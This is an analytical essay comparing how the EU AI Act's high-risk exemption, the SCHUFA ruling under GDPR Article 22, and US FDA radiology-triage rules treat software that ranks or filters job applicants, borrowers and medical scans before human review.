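The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but places detailed requirements on them, including human oversight. A system is normally high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Article 6(3) lets the provider, usually the company that develops the system, exempt it if it is intended for at least one of four purposes. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reproduces the conditions, which in short are:

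- (a) to perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) to improve the result of an activity that a human has already completed
- (c) to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- (d) to perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work.

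The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret condition (d) much more narrowly than its wording, which seems broad enough to cover almost any triage model. Indexing files or showing an official the relevant law counts as preparatory, but evaluating the particular case or recommending what to do about it does not. Scoring and ranking do not count as narrow procedural tasks either. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, but not if it hides some of them or labels them "less useful".

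The Commission also says that a human reviewer does not make a system low-risk. A provider can cite human involvement only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Splitting a pipeline into small components does not make it low-risk either, because components whose joint output materially influences a decision count as one system.

Providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. Before selling a system, they must write an assessment that states its purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. They must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission's list of what the assessment should contain does not include error rates, so a provider could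 complete it without knowing how many cases the system wrongly rejects.

### The position in late 2026

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It simplified the registration of exempt systems but kept the duties to register and document them. It also confirmed that if a type of system is on the market by a cut-off date, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

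The European Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. In July, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) called the draft the reference text for companies that classify their systems before the rules apply. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

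### A model that removes job applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. A model scores their CVs and drops 800, and a recruiter reads the other 200. The vendor says that the recruiter makes the decision, which is true only for those 200. Under the draft guidelines, the vendor's claim to the exemption fails:

1. Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications, so the model is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption.
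2. Scoring a CV evaluates the applicant, so the task is neither narrowly procedural nor preparatory. Conditions (b) and (c) require a completed human activity or assessment, and nobody has read the applications yet.
3. Even if the model met one of the conditions, it uses personal data to predict how well someone would do the job. That is profiling, which rules out the exemption.

The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which software checks applicants' backgrounds and an employer may exclude those the software flags as high risk "before a caseworker reviews their file". Human review is formally part of the process, but the Commission still classes the software as high-risk.

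The vendor would not gain the exemption by ranking all 1,000 applicants instead. The Commission also treats software that picks out the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. This is reasonable, because a recruiter who stops after five names has in effect removed the other 995. But it also means Article 6(3) gives the vendor no reason to prefer a design that lets recruiters see every applicant.

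Some tools that the Commission would exempt can still lose applicants. One example in the guidelines is software that organises CVs into a searchable database. If it misreads someone's degree, that person will not appear when a recruiter searches for that degree, and nobody may ever open the CV. Another example, a tool that checks professional licences against official registers, is safer because it passes any problem to staff, so an applicant whom it wrongly marks as "not confirmed" gets a second look.

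McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that many organisations had hoped to use the exemption to avoid high-risk classification, and concludes that it offers "limited relief". But high-risk classification does not require the employer to have anyone read the 800 rejected applications. A recruiter who carefully oversees the other 200 could still know nothing about the model's misses.

### When a credit score is a decision

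SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who had been refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked how the company had calculated it and wanted the data erased. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the EU Court of Justice, where it became *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

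The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decision, because any harm came from the independent decisions of the lenders who used its scores. The Court rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review.

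Verfassungsblog (2023) describes two parts of the Court's reasoning. First, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so in practice the score determined the outcome. Second, the Court was concerned about a gap in people's rights. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer would have to ask the bank, which may not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would not have the same duty to explain them.

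The Court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling does not make every score an automated decision, because a lender might give a score little weight. Michalsons quotes the ruling in full.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that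 the credit agency must comply, not just the lender. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Such an explanation may help one rejected person find a mistake, but it will not show how many others the company wrongly rejected.

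If the employer ran the hiring model itself, Article 22 would probably apply even without the SCHUFA ruling, because nobody reads the 800 applications that the model drops. The ruling matters more if an outside vendor supplies the scores and a recruiter formally rejects each applicant. Suppose the recruiter opens all 800 low-scoring applications and rejects 795. The recruiter may have drawn strongly on the scores, or may have judged each application independently and agreed with the scores because they were accurate. We can't tell which from the agreement alone, particularly as reviewers in experiments often defer to AI output. Having the recruiter judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores would give better evidence.

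### The American class for radiology triage software

The FDA's definition of radiological triage and notification software, in 21 CFR 892.2080, requires the software to leave every case in the reading queue and run in parallel with the standard of care. If it misses a stroke, it sends no alert, but a radiologist still reads the scan in the usual way.

The two conditions exclude different designs. In Spain's AITIC trial, the AI strategy left low-risk mammograms unread, so software used that way would remove cases from the queue. Sweden's MASAI trial kept every case in the queue but used one reader instead of two for most exams, which changes the standard of care wherever double reading is the norm.

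Software that clears normal scans without a doctor reading them therefore falls outside this American class, and its maker would need a different authorisation from the FDA. The agency has authorised software that works this way in eye care. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, checks photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and patients with a negative result are told to return in a year without an eye specialist having looked at their images. The supporting study compared the software's results with expert grading for both negative and positive results, so the researchers could count the cases it missed.

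European rules do not outright prohibit software from clearing scans that no radiologist has read. The permitted uses of medical software depend on the intended purpose for which it is certified. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality. Such a certificate covers a particular product and use, so it does not allow a hospital to leave mammograms unread.

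The AI Act will add further requirements. Medical software that needs an outside body's approval can be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers regulated products. The European Commission states that the exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply under that article, so a maker will not be able to avoid the requirements by calling its software triage, whether it ranks scans or removes them. These rules apply from 2 August 2028, eight months after those for Annex III.

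### Whether preparatory tools deserve lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point to the cost of compliance. The European Union itself concedes that the burden has been heavier than expected. Software that schedules interviews cannot reject anyone, so testing it like a system that chooses candidates would waste money. Strict rules may also push employers to replace an AI filter with a worse method, such as having a tired recruiter skim 1,000 CVs or using a simple keyword search that falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

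They can also argue that a responsible person protects the people affected. If a recruiter must justify each rejection, an applicant can challenge someone who knows the case, and the employer cannot blame the software. This protection works only if the recruiter has considered the application.

The objection is that rejected people have no such reviewer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are well qualified and the model passes 60 of them. The recruiter hires one of the 60 for the only vacancy, so the employer loses little by missing the other 40, who never had a chance. A hospital that misses a cancer has failed at its task, but an employer can miss most of the good applicants and still fill the job. The employer saves the time it would take to read 800 applications, while the applicants bear most of the harm from the misses, so the employer is likely to choose a stricter filter than the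 applicants would.

The case for lighter rules is therefore much stronger for a tool that leaves every case with a careful reader than for one that removes cases. Of the three rules, only the American one makes this distinction explicitly:

| Rule | What matters | Model ranks cases and a person reads them all | Model removes cases unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the model evaluates the case | Not exempt if the ranking evaluates people | Not exempt if the filter evaluates people |
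| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the final decision depends on the model | Probably not an automated decision if the person judges independently | An automated decision if the effect on the person is significant |
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Whether every case stays in the queue and gets standard care | Can fall within the class | Outside the class |

The American rule, however, describes the product and not how a hospital uses it. If radiologists stop reading the scans that the software doesn't flag, the software still matches its description, although the hospital has departed from the standard of care. The SCHUFA ruling handles this kind of change better because it depends on how people use the output. A credit score can be an automated decision if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only one piece of information if the bank investigates every application.
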